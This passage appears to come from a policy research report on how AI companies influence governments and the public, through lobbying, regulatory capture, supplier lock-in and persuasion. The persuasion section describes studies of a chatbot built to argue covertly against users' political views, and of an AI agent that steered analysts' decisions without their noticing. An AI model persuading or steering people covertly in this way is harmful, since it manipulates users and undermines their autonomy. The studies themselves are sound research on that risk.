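These advertisements are public, but voters who see one about MAGA can't easily connect it with AI policy, whereas the candidate it helps will usually find out who paid for it. An oversight body could measure this gap by matching the funders named in FEC filings with the advertisements in the libraries that Google and other platforms publish, then reporting what share of each funder's advertisements mention the funder's business.

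Leading the Future also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, which says it has signed up more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* traced the sign-ups to advertisements costing between $500,000 and $600,000, or about a dollar per supporter. In a press release about a WIRED investigation, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the industry on these issues, accused the nonprofit of paying social media influencers without disclosing the source of the money. A legislator who hears from supporters like these may mistake a company's request for public opinion.

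### Staff, secondments and expert groups

Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counts 307 lobbyists for six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, in the first quarter of 2026, or slightly more than one for every two members of Congress. Issue One is an advocacy group that supports tighter regulation of the industry, but it took the number from federal filings. Thirty of the lobbyists worked for outside firms with two or more of the six companies as clients. Even when there is no bill to argue about, a permanent staff can get to know officials and explain the technology to them. When a bill does arrive, those officials may already see it in the companies' terms. Headcount may therefore be a better measure than spending of a company's ongoing access to officials, although it too leaves out policy staff who do not meet the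 legal definition of a lobbyist.

Movement of people between companies and government is harder to track. American lobbyists must disclose senior government posts held in the previous 20 years, so their filings show when a senior official leaves to lobby for an AI company, but not when one leaves to manage the company's government products or when an engineer moves from the company into government. Secondments, in which a company lends an employee to a government for a year or so, may appear only in personnel files. Seats on expert groups are easier to count because governments often publish the members' names, as the European Commission does.

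An oversight body could build the missing dataset by recording the previous and next employer of everyone in the few hundred posts that matter most for AI policy and purchasing. A high share of former AI company staff would not prove much by itself, because AI companies are an obvious place for governments to hire people who understand these systems. Comparing decisions would be more informative. If the housing ministry gave similar purchasing cases to two teams, one with former employees of the supplier and one without, any difference in their choices would be a rough measure of the influence that came with the staff.

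### Regulatory capture and paid research

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry comes to dominate the agencies or legislators that oversee it. George Stigler, the economist who formalised the theory, thought regulation usually ended this way. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where innovation is rapid, resources are concentrated and the industry knows much more than its regulators, and that AI meets all three conditions. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and co-authors, is one of the earlier studies of capture in AI governance. A central worry in this literature is that regulators rely on technical expertise that the companies they regulate are often best placed to produce.

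Companies can also influence the research that regulators read. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews work arguing that AI companies control much of the data and computing power researchers need, fund academic research and sponsor academic events, much as tobacco and fossil fuel companies funded science that suited them. Funders can shape research without telling anyone what to find. If a company gives free computing time to scholars who study how to make models more capable, and nobody does the same for scholars who study how ministries become dependent on those models, regulators will eventually have many papers on the first subject and few on the second.

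Funding statements in published papers show who paid for the research, but they do not cover projects that nobody funded. A better test would compare what funded and unfunded researchers went on to study, using grants awarded partly by lottery or applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off. Think tanks are harder to study because many do not publish full donor lists. Even when a donation is public, its use can be hard to trace. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections. FEC records would not show what the money paid for instead.

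### Finding influence in the text of rules

US federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final rule. Researchers can therefore compare the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence through this process, but later studies by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that it did.

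Agencies often mention a comment without acting on it. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments to protect themselves in court, particularly comments from well-resourced groups. Counting how often an agency mentions a company would therefore overstate the company's influence.

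Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied individual obligations within rules, such as a deadline or a duty to report. They examined 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and 70,075 comments on them. Software extracted each obligation from the proposed and final texts, and a language model matched comments to the obligations they addressed. The researchers then classified each proposed obligation as kept, reworded, changed in substance or dropped.

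Obligations that five or more commenters addressed changed 69.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. This gap may not reflect influence, because the association was weaker and could have been due to chance when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule. Perhaps some rules attract both more comments and more revision. Whether commenters were for or against an obligation also made no clear difference. The agency revised 62.3% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter.

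Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed, which is the most important result for this subject. Something other than the comments led to those revisions. It could have been private meetings, second thoughts inside the agency, pressure from the White House or, in more recent rules, an AI system that helped with the drafting. A method that starts from requests can't identify which. It also misses influence on the proposed rule itself, because it takes that rule as its starting point. If a company's influence had already shaped the proposal, the company would want no changes, and the comparison would show no influence.

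Similarity of wording is a poor guide to what a change means. Replacing "30 days" with "300 days" adds one character but could transform a rule, while an editor can rewrite a whole paragraph without affecting anyone's duties. Fan and Yao checked their results by hand and found that their text-similarity software could not reliably distinguish substantive changes from editorial ones. Shared AI systems will probably add another problem, because a company's lobbyist and an official who draft with the same assistant may produce similar texts without reading each other's work. Researchers who want to use matching phrases as evidence will need to know how often the assistant produces those phrases anyway.

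### Which evidence reaches AI regulators

In a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues examined the evidence people submit to US agencies that are considering AI rules. They began with 13,698 comments on 40 rulemakings and requests for information from 10 agencies. After removing documents shorter than two pages, near-duplicates and some other files, they had 2,664. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited, and the researchers sorted these into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They then compared six types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

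Businesses cited less than every other group except individuals, which is not what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society organisations, governments and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which they often represent, so companies may be describing their experience and leaving the legal case to their associations.

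The researchers also found that over half of commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and businesses were not unusual in this. But 38 commenters, 5% of the total, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen of them were civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

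Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments *alone* let industry capture regulators through information. This seems right within the study's limits, but the study measures the evidence commenters supply, not how regulators use it. Many of the dockets had not led to a rule, so there was no outcome to compare. The researchers also left out reports attached to comments, where a company might put its technical material. And a company has less need to cite anything in a public comment if its staff already brief the agency or the agency's officials already read its papers.

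Researchers could next check, for each source that an agency cites in a final rule, whether a commenter supplied it, who paid for it and whether the agency had cited it before the consultation opened. If a large share of the sources that nobody submitted came from one company's laboratory, or from the answers of one company's AI assistant, that would be evidence of influence without a request, although the agency might have cited the work because it was the best available. Agencies would have to record how officials found their sources, which few have had any reason to do.

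### Why spending can rise or fall

A company may spend more because it is losing, since one that is getting what it wants has less reason to hire lobbyists. The growth that POGO recorded came as AI faced criticism from both parties, and Issue One linked the wider industry's spending early in the year to defeats in court. Combined totals can also mislead, because the spenders may want opposite things. Leading the Future supports a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws, while Public First Action wants states to keep their authority. The money they spent against each other shows how much each cared about the result, but the total doesn't measure the AI industry's influence over it.

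A fall in reported spending is even harder to interpret. The company may have given up, may no longer need to ask, or may have moved its requests to a channel with weaker disclosure rules. Other records can help distinguish between these explanations.

| What to measure | The company has given up | It no longer needs to ask | It has changed channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions on issues where it has a known position | Go against it more often | Keep going its way | Could go either way |
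| Plans it would dislike that officials drop before publication | No increase | Increase | No clear pattern |
| Spending by trade associations and nonprofits that it funds | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | Rising |
| The government's ability to replace it as a supplier | No clear pattern | Often low | No clear pattern |

The AI super PACs' retreat in the autumn of 2026 fits the first explanation best. According to Sledge's analysis, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and campaign finance observers attributed this to the public's growing dislike of AI. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The election results then went against the super PACs. Meta's lobbying spending is harder to interpret. It fell by 15% in the second quarter, to $5.99 million, and stayed at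 about that level in the third, but the totals don't show whether the company was losing arguments, winning them or having fewer of them.

Abandoned plans would probably be the most revealing measurement in the table, but they are also the hardest to obtain because ministries rarely keep a list of ideas that someone dropped after an informal conversation. An audit office with access to internal drafts could sample them each year and ask the officials involved why each one went no further. The audit would undercount plans dropped for fear of a supplier's reaction, because some officials would not admit to that fear and others would not remember it. But if that number rose while the supplier's lobbying fell, there would be reason to investigate.

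## How can a government's dependence on an AI supplier be measured?

Governments mostly become dependent on AI suppliers by buying from them, so contract records give some idea of how much a government needs a supplier. The records show much less about how easily the government could replace that supplier, which is the other half of Emerson's account, because few governments record how long leaving a supplier would take.

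### From a one-dollar offer to a renewal

The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. In August 2025, it announced that agencies could have OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025), and two weeks later it added Google's Gemini for $0.47 (GSA, 2025). Anthropic offered Claude for $1. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI tools through GSA's OneGov programme, and about 3.4 million people had access to the tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

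At a price of $1, an official has little reason to compare suppliers, and dependence then grows through ordinary work. If the housing ministry took such an offer, it would first connect the assistant to its case files, and a manager might have the assistant check each application before a caseworker opens it. Staff would learn which instructions work and which mistakes to expect. Some would build small tools with it, such as a template that turns a tenant's letter into a case summary, and probably nobody would keep a list of these tools. All this raises the *switching cost* (the money, time and performance the ministry would lose by moving to another supplier) while the price stays at $1.

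Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the OneGov deals may create little technical lock-in but that behavioural lock-in already exists. She told a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account and the projects in it. She also pointed to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's warning about below-cost first offers, which suppliers can use to win a customer and recover the loss later. But a company might also charge $1 to learn how agencies use its product, and GSA wanted fast adoption, so the price alone doesn't show that a supplier plans to trap agencies.

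The last step is renewal without competition. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. Ten months later, shortly before the discount ended, it announced plans to award Anthropic a contract without open competition (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). The department listed needs that several companies could meet, such as chat, drafting and summarising. It argued that only Claude would do because the requirement was to continue the existing Claude deployment, an argument that would apply equally to any product already in use.

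Tillipman told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. That is a fair reading, although HHS described the award as an interim measure and plans a competition that could produce several winners. Buyers often extend a contract to avoid a gap in service. The department had also begun to move one tool, the Food and Drug Administration's Elsa chatbot, from Claude to Gemini earlier in the year. The evidence of dependence would be stronger if the competition never took place, or if Anthropic won it despite a rival's better offer.

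Dependence can also make a buyer less watchful. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI supplier and a customer that decides how closely to monitor it. Monitoring is worth paying for only if the customer can act on what it finds, for instance by leaving or winning compensation. If the customer could recover a share δ of its losses with good evidence, a switching cost of s reduces that share to

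δ / (1 + s)

so half of it remains at s = 1 and a tenth at s = 9. In their worked example, going from s = 1 to s = 9 cuts monitoring from 0.10 to 0.03. The supplier then does less to prevent harm, and the chance of harm rises from 27% to 37%. Burnat and Davidson chose the parameters, so the numbers illustrate the direction of the effect and not its size. Still, if the direction is right, the most dependent ministries will tend to know least about their suppliers, which is a reason to have someone else do the measuring.

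### What happened when the offers ended

The three main offers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. In August, agencies had only hints about what would follow, and these turned out to be a poor guide. FedScoop found that a reseller's page for Gemini required customers to renew at a price per user, OpenAI's referred to tiers based on the number of users, and Anthropic's gave no renewal terms.

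| Supplier | First offer | Terms in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until the end of February 2027 |

OpenAI and Anthropic now charge for tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google has kept the old price through two extensions, the second in November. Neither token deal has a minimum purchase, so an agency can stop using the product without penalty. However, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites the analyst firm Gartner's view that usage pricing makes costs difficult to predict, and a Forrester analyst's warning that a few heavy users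 can account for much of the total.

An oversight body could test how easily agencies switch suppliers, because the offers end at different times. Agencies have had to pay for each use of ChatGPT since October and each use of Claude since November, while Gemini is still almost free. If switching were easy and the products equivalent, a lot of work should have moved to Gemini by now. Usage logs would be most informative from agencies that already had two or three of the tools, since their staff only had to open a different window. The test would be imperfect, because some officials will have stayed with a tool they think is better, and an offer that ends in February is a poor reason to retrain a department. But it would give better evidence of how hard it is to switch than any figure GSA has published so far.

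### Why spending is a poor measure

If each of the first 120 OneGov orders cost $1 or less, the government paid at most $120 in total, and someone who searched the payment records for dependence would have found almost nothing. GSA estimated in September 2026 that its AI agreements for the same tools had saved about $1.4 billion and extended access to roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 in savings per employee. That savings figure doesn't measure dependence either, because it counts discounts on products that some employees may never have opened. OpenAI reported over 1 million users across federal, state and local government, well below the number of people with access to the various tools.

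The same problem affects the usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, one squares each supplier's percentage share and adds up the results. A single supplier gives 10,000, and many tiny ones give a number close to zero. For the three suppliers that divide the housing ministry's AI work 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

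The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. This threshold is of little use inside one ministry, because even five equal suppliers would give an index of 2,000, and few ministries would want to use six.

These are shares of work. Suppose supplier A charges $1 a year under a promotional offer, B charges $300,000 and C charges $200,000. A's share of spending is then practically zero, B's is 60% and C's is 40%, so the index based on spending is 3,600 + 1,600 = 5,200. If the offer ends the next year and A charges $500,000, the spending shares become 50%, 30% and 20%, and the index falls to 3,800. This makes the ministry appear less concentrated, although nobody changed how they worked.

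So an oversight body needs measures of work and of the difficulty of leaving, and has to collect them from several places.

| Measure | Possible data sources | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of spending | Contract and payment records | Nearly free products barely appear |
| Share of critical tasks | Inventories of AI uses, usage logs, interviews | Managers disagree about what is critical |
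| Concentration index | Shares of spending or of tasks | Ignores how hard each supplier is to replace |
| Approved alternatives | Security approvals, purchasing catalogues | Nobody may have tried them on the ministry's work |
| Re-tender and switching rates | Contract notices and awards | Satisfied customers also stay |
| Cost of moving data and rebuilding tools | Trial migrations, quotes from rivals | Unlisted tools go uncounted |
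| Exit time | Drills, past migrations | An estimate without a drill is mostly a guess |
| Shared suppliers | Subcontractor lists, technical documents | Suppliers can change models between reviews |

Approved alternatives are the easiest of these to count. GSA's *Buy SI* price list ("SI", for super intelligence, now replaces "AI") offers federal agencies assistants from five companies. HHS therefore nominally had other suppliers when it decided that only Claude was suitable. A better measure would count only the alternatives that a ministry has tried on its own cases within the past year.

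The *re-tender rate* is the share of expiring contracts that a ministry opens to competition, and the *switching rate* is the share that goes to a new supplier. If a ministry always holds a competition and the incumbent always wins, the ministry may depend on the incumbent, or the incumbent may simply be the best. The bids can help distinguish these explanations. When rivals regularly offer a better service at a lower price and still lose because switching would be too disruptive, the price gap gives a rough minimum for what the ministry thinks switching would cost.

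### Two ministries with the same index

*Exit time* is the time between deciding to leave a supplier and having the work run acceptably without it. Suppose two housing ministries each split their work 50%, 30% and 20% among three suppliers, which gives both an index of 3,800, and both want to replace supplier A. The first has a standing contract with an alternative, keeps its files in a common format and has few custom tools. The second has none of these advantages.

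| Step | First ministry | Second ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose and contract a replacement | 0 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Export and convert data | 1 week | 8 weeks |
| Rebuild custom tools | 2 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Retrain staff and run both systems side by side | 3 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Total, one step after another | 6 weeks | 76 weeks |

The second ministry could cut the total to 68 weeks by exporting its data while it looks for a replacement. It can't shorten the rest much, because it needs to know which system it is moving to before it rebuilds its tools.

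*Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (Ruohonen, Stark and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of dependence for cloud computing. It multiplies α, the share of a system's components that run on one supplier's cloud, by β, the strength of lock-in, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how hard those components are to move. Both ministries have an α of about 0.5 for supplier A. If β is 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, their scores are about 0.05 and 0.45.

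β is hard to set. Ruohonen and colleagues suggest a value above 0.9 for cloud services in Europe, because customers there rarely manage to leave. But if every ministry gets the same β, the score again reflects only α, and the two ministries look alike. Ruohonen and colleagues also doubt that migration time can be estimated robustly. They are probably right about a whole government, but a ministry can move one team's work to a rival supplier for two weeks and time the switch. Even a rough result from such a drill seems better than an assumed β.

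### Suppliers behind the suppliers

The index also depends on which companies one counts. If suppliers B and C rent the same underlying model, counting them as one supplier raises the index from 3,800 to 5,000. If that model and supplier A's model run in the same company's data centres, the index for cloud computing is 10,000.

A product's name can hide its supplier. The Food and Drug Administration's chatbot Elsa used Claude, so the same company was the supplier for both Elsa and the assistant available to HHS employees. A count of chatbots by name would have missed this. Contract records can also hide suppliers, because agencies buy several OneGov products through resellers, and the company that receives the payment may not be the one that makes the model.

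In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments on large language models, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that government purchases of these models are often confidential, and assume that more exist than the public record shows. They advise governments to diversify software suppliers, chips, technical experts and even energy sources. To follow that advice, a government would need a separate concentration index for each layer, because a ministry with four assistants may still depend on one cloud provider.

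### What the rules already require

Financial regulation has gone furthest in measuring dependence on suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for information technology services, which can include AI. For services that support critical or important functions, firms must record on a standard form how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether they have an exit plan and have identified an alternative, and which subcontractors help provide the service. They must also test their exit plans. These rules cover many of the measures in the table above, although firms assess their own ability to leave a supplier.

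European supervisors combine the registers to find suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system, then oversee those suppliers directly. Their first list, from November 2025, included 19 companies, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that reaches an AI model through its cloud provider may report mainly a dependence on that provider.

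The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, published a report in October 2025 on how those authorities could monitor AI adoption. It discusses indicators of how much firms rely on outside AI suppliers, how concentrated those suppliers are and how easily firms could replace them. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring and lacked comparable data. The report is advisory and does not require banks to supply anything.

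DORA does not cover a housing ministry. The closest equivalent for governments is still a proposal, the European Commission's Cloud and AI Development Act of June 2026. According to Ruohonen and colleagues, it would require risk assessments of public-sector cloud use, including whether a body should use more than one supplier. If an assessment found undue risk, the body would have twelve months to move. The second ministry, which needs 68 weeks, would miss that deadline by about four months, and it would benefit from knowing this before the twelve months begin.

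In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, tells agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI by seeking contract terms on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, and transparent pricing. The General Services Administration (GSA) was still citing the memorandum as the basis for its AI agreements in late November 2026. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to calculate how long it would take to leave a supplier or to publish how dependent they are on one. GSA's purchasing advice covers pilots, data protection and spending limits, but not how to leave a supplier.

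GSA has also been drafting a standard AI clause for contracts. In *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) thought the first version identified the right problem but went too far. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the revised version. One concern was that it might exclude open-source AI. This matters for dependence because a model an agency can run on its own machines is one of the few alternatives no supplier can withdraw.

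### Does AI make it easier to leave?

All these measures could soon be out of date if AI makes it easy to switch suppliers. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) argues that organisations can now build more of their own software with AI coding agents. They still depend on whoever supplies the agents, but Klotz considers this less binding than dependence on a finished application, because several companies offer comparable models and the organisation owns the code and can take it elsewhere. On this view, the housing ministry could have a rival's agent rebuild its custom tools and switch suppliers in a few weeks.

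Klotz is more cautious about software that organisations continue to buy, where suppliers' own AI features can deepen lock-in. In May 2026 he also listed old systems with undocumented rules among the things coding agents handle badly. Agents have improved since, but even a better agent can't look up a rule that only a retired caseworker remembers.

Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects the dependence to shift rather than shrink. An organisation that produces software with AI agents adapts its instructions, tests, knowledge bases and staff skills to a particular model or platform, so it may own all its code and still struggle to change it without the supplier. She calls this *software production lock-in*. To detect it, a ministry would have to examine things that a software inventory doesn't cover, such as the tests it uses to decide whether an agent's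 work is acceptable.

Models are also probably not interchangeable in what they emphasise or overlook. Carvao points out in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors They Are Buying Different Policy* that when an agency changes suppliers, it may change what the system notices, plays down or misses. Two assistants could do equally well on a general test of summarising, yet one might put cost first in a consultation summary and the other fairness. A ministry that switches would have to check for such differences, which adds to its exit time.

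Klotz is probably right about code. Under the second ministry's exit plan, if agents rebuilt its custom tools ten times faster, that step would take 3 weeks instead of 30, and the whole exit would fall from 68 weeks to 41. Nearly all of the remaining time would go to buying a replacement and retraining staff. The ministry could shorten the purchase by keeping a standing contract with a second supplier. Retraining is closer to what Schieferdecker has in mind, and a yearly drill that moved a real team to a rival model, with the team's code already converted, would show whether she is right.

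## Could surveys show that AI is shifting public opinion?

Contract records can show which AI systems a ministry relies on, but not how those systems affect the opinions of people who use them at home. More than a billion people now use AI, and some of them ask it about politics. If a popular assistant leaned slightly towards one side of an argument, its operator could shift public opinion without making a demand or buying an advertisement, and perhaps without knowing it. The best experiment so far suggests that such a shift would be too small for ordinary opinion polls to detect, and even a visible shift would be hard to trace to AI.

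### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that the researchers had built to argue covertly against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

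The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's views are spread), equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The experiment is better evidence that the covert effect was small than that it was exactly 0.034 standard deviations. If the three groups were about equal, each had some 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two group averages would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views might reduce this to 0.05. Both margins are larger than 0.034, so on this rough calculation the covert effect could be zero, but it could not be anywhere near 0.36.

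An average of this kind also does not show how often the subject came up. If only one user in ten ever mentioned the policy, the effect among those users would have been about 0.34 standard deviations, nearly as large as that of the open conversation. If everyone discussed the policy every week, the covert arguments were weak. The difference matters to an oversight body because in the first case the average effect could grow quickly once the policy was in the news and more people asked about it.

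The timing of the comparison may also favour open persuasion, because the open conversation came at the end and its effect had presumably not yet faded. If it later faded as much as the effects in a long follow-up described below, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after several months.

The covert chatbot argued against whatever each user already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. A national poll would show only the net change, which could be close to zero even if both shifts were large.

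### Open persuasion in experiments

The 21-point shift is in line with results from other experiments that assign people to a persuasive conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes two survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven AI models. In the first, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. Chatbots that argued against a $15 minimum wage moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a campaign advertisement, which the researchers estimated from an earlier study's data. The researchers asked for people's opinions immediately afterwards.

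The largest study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK, covering 707 positions on political issues. The average persuasive set-up moved people by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and the researchers estimated that combining the most effective methods would move them by 15.9. These points measure how much people agree with a position, so they can't be compared directly with changes in the share of people who support a policy. Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

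Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments that included 18,978 conversations. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1) and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did (4.3 to 7.5). AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. When the researchers limited AI to messages of human length at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

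Among participants who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with one model, GPT-4o, remained after a month.

### Why ordinary use is different

Political scientists divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) took account of both steps when comparing the cost of persuading voters by chatbot and by ordinary campaigning. An experiment that assigns people to a persuasive conversation ensures that they receive the message, so it measures only whether they accept it. In ordinary life, most people never have the conversation. David Rand points out in AIhub's *AI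 chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that people have to engage with a chatbot before it can persuade them, which is a high bar.

If 5% of adults had a conversation that moved them by 12.9 points, average opinion would move by about 0.6 of a point. If 1.9 points of that shift remained months later, the average would be about 0.1 of a point from where it started.

A covert chatbot also can't make as many arguments. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Someone who wants help with a household budget will not read through 37 claims about tax policy, and would probably become suspicious after a few.

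Secrecy probably didn't weaken the covert chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces its effect, so hiding the intent should make it more persuasive. People may also resist software less than they resist other people. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which an AI wrote every reply but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. Low exposure is therefore a more likely explanation for the small effect, though the covert chatbot may also have made weaker arguments.

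Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasion found in studies has not carried over to the real world, since there is no evidence of it there even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. This is a reasonable challenge to predictions of enormous effects, but a much weaker one to predictions of small effects, because existing surveys would not detect them.

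### How many people would a survey need?

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d. For the covert effect, d is 0.034, so

n = 2 × 2.80² / 0.034² ≈ 13,600

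A typical persuasion experiment is much smaller. *The As-If Machine* (2026), for instance, aimed for 300 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

Polls usually report percentages, which need a slightly different formula. If support for a policy moves from p₁ to p₂, each poll needs

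n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Two polls would each need about 39,000 people to reliably detect a change from 50% to 51%. An ordinary national poll interviews about 1,000, so two of them can reliably detect only changes of about 6 points or more.

| Comparison | Size of effect | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two random groups, one open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | About 120 per group |
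| Two random groups, eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 13,600 per group |
| Two separate polls | 6 points | 1,100 per poll |
| Two separate polls | 3 points | 4,400 per poll |
| Two separate polls | 1 point | 39,000 per poll |
| The same people interviewed twice, 10% of whom change their answer | 1 point | 7,800 in total |
| Two national polls, where only a quarter of the public uses the assistant | 1 point among users | 630,000 per poll |

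The last row is the realistic case for a single product. If a quarter of adults use an assistant and it shifts their opinion by 1 point, national opinion shifts by only a quarter of a point, and detecting that takes a sample sixteen times as large as detecting a 1-point national shift.

Researchers could combine dozens of ordinary polls, but the extra interviews would reduce only random error. Polling firms word questions differently, reach different people and weight answers differently, which can easily change results by more than 1 point. Estimates of how many US adults have used AI for information about elections range from 8% to 40%, depending on how the question is asked, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. An oversight body would need to ask the same questions in the same order for years.

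A survey would also need to ask about more than which side people are on. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no sign that AI could strengthen them. A poll that asks only for people's positions might miss this loss of confidence. It might also miss changes in what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behaviour, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated.

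### A shift with many possible causes

Suppose an oversight body pays for the huge polls and finds that support for more generous housing benefits fell from 52% to 49% in the year after an update to a popular assistant. Over the same year, rents rose, the government published a tight budget and newspapers covered a benefit fraud case. The polls can't show whether the fall in support was due to the update or to one of these other events.

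A survey could compare people who use the assistant with people who don't, but the two groups may already differ in age, education and work, and may react differently to the same event, such as a new budget. Non-users also read articles that journalists drafted with the assistant and talk to relatives who use it. If this shifts their views as well, the comparison will understate the assistant's effect. Public opinion can also influence the assistant. If a developer trains its next model on recent writing, the model will pick up changes in opinion that have already happened, so the assistant's answers and the polls could move together even though the public moved first.

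Asking people whether AI changed their minds is easy but probably useless. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 experienced data analysts an AI agent that leaned towards one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip, at each of several decisions. On analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

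That experiment is still a good model for solving the attribution problem. A coin flip determined the direction of each lean, so nothing about the analysts or the data could explain why the analysts' decisions followed it. An oversight body needs something close to random assignment to attribute a change in public opinion to AI with similar confidence.

### Creating a comparison group

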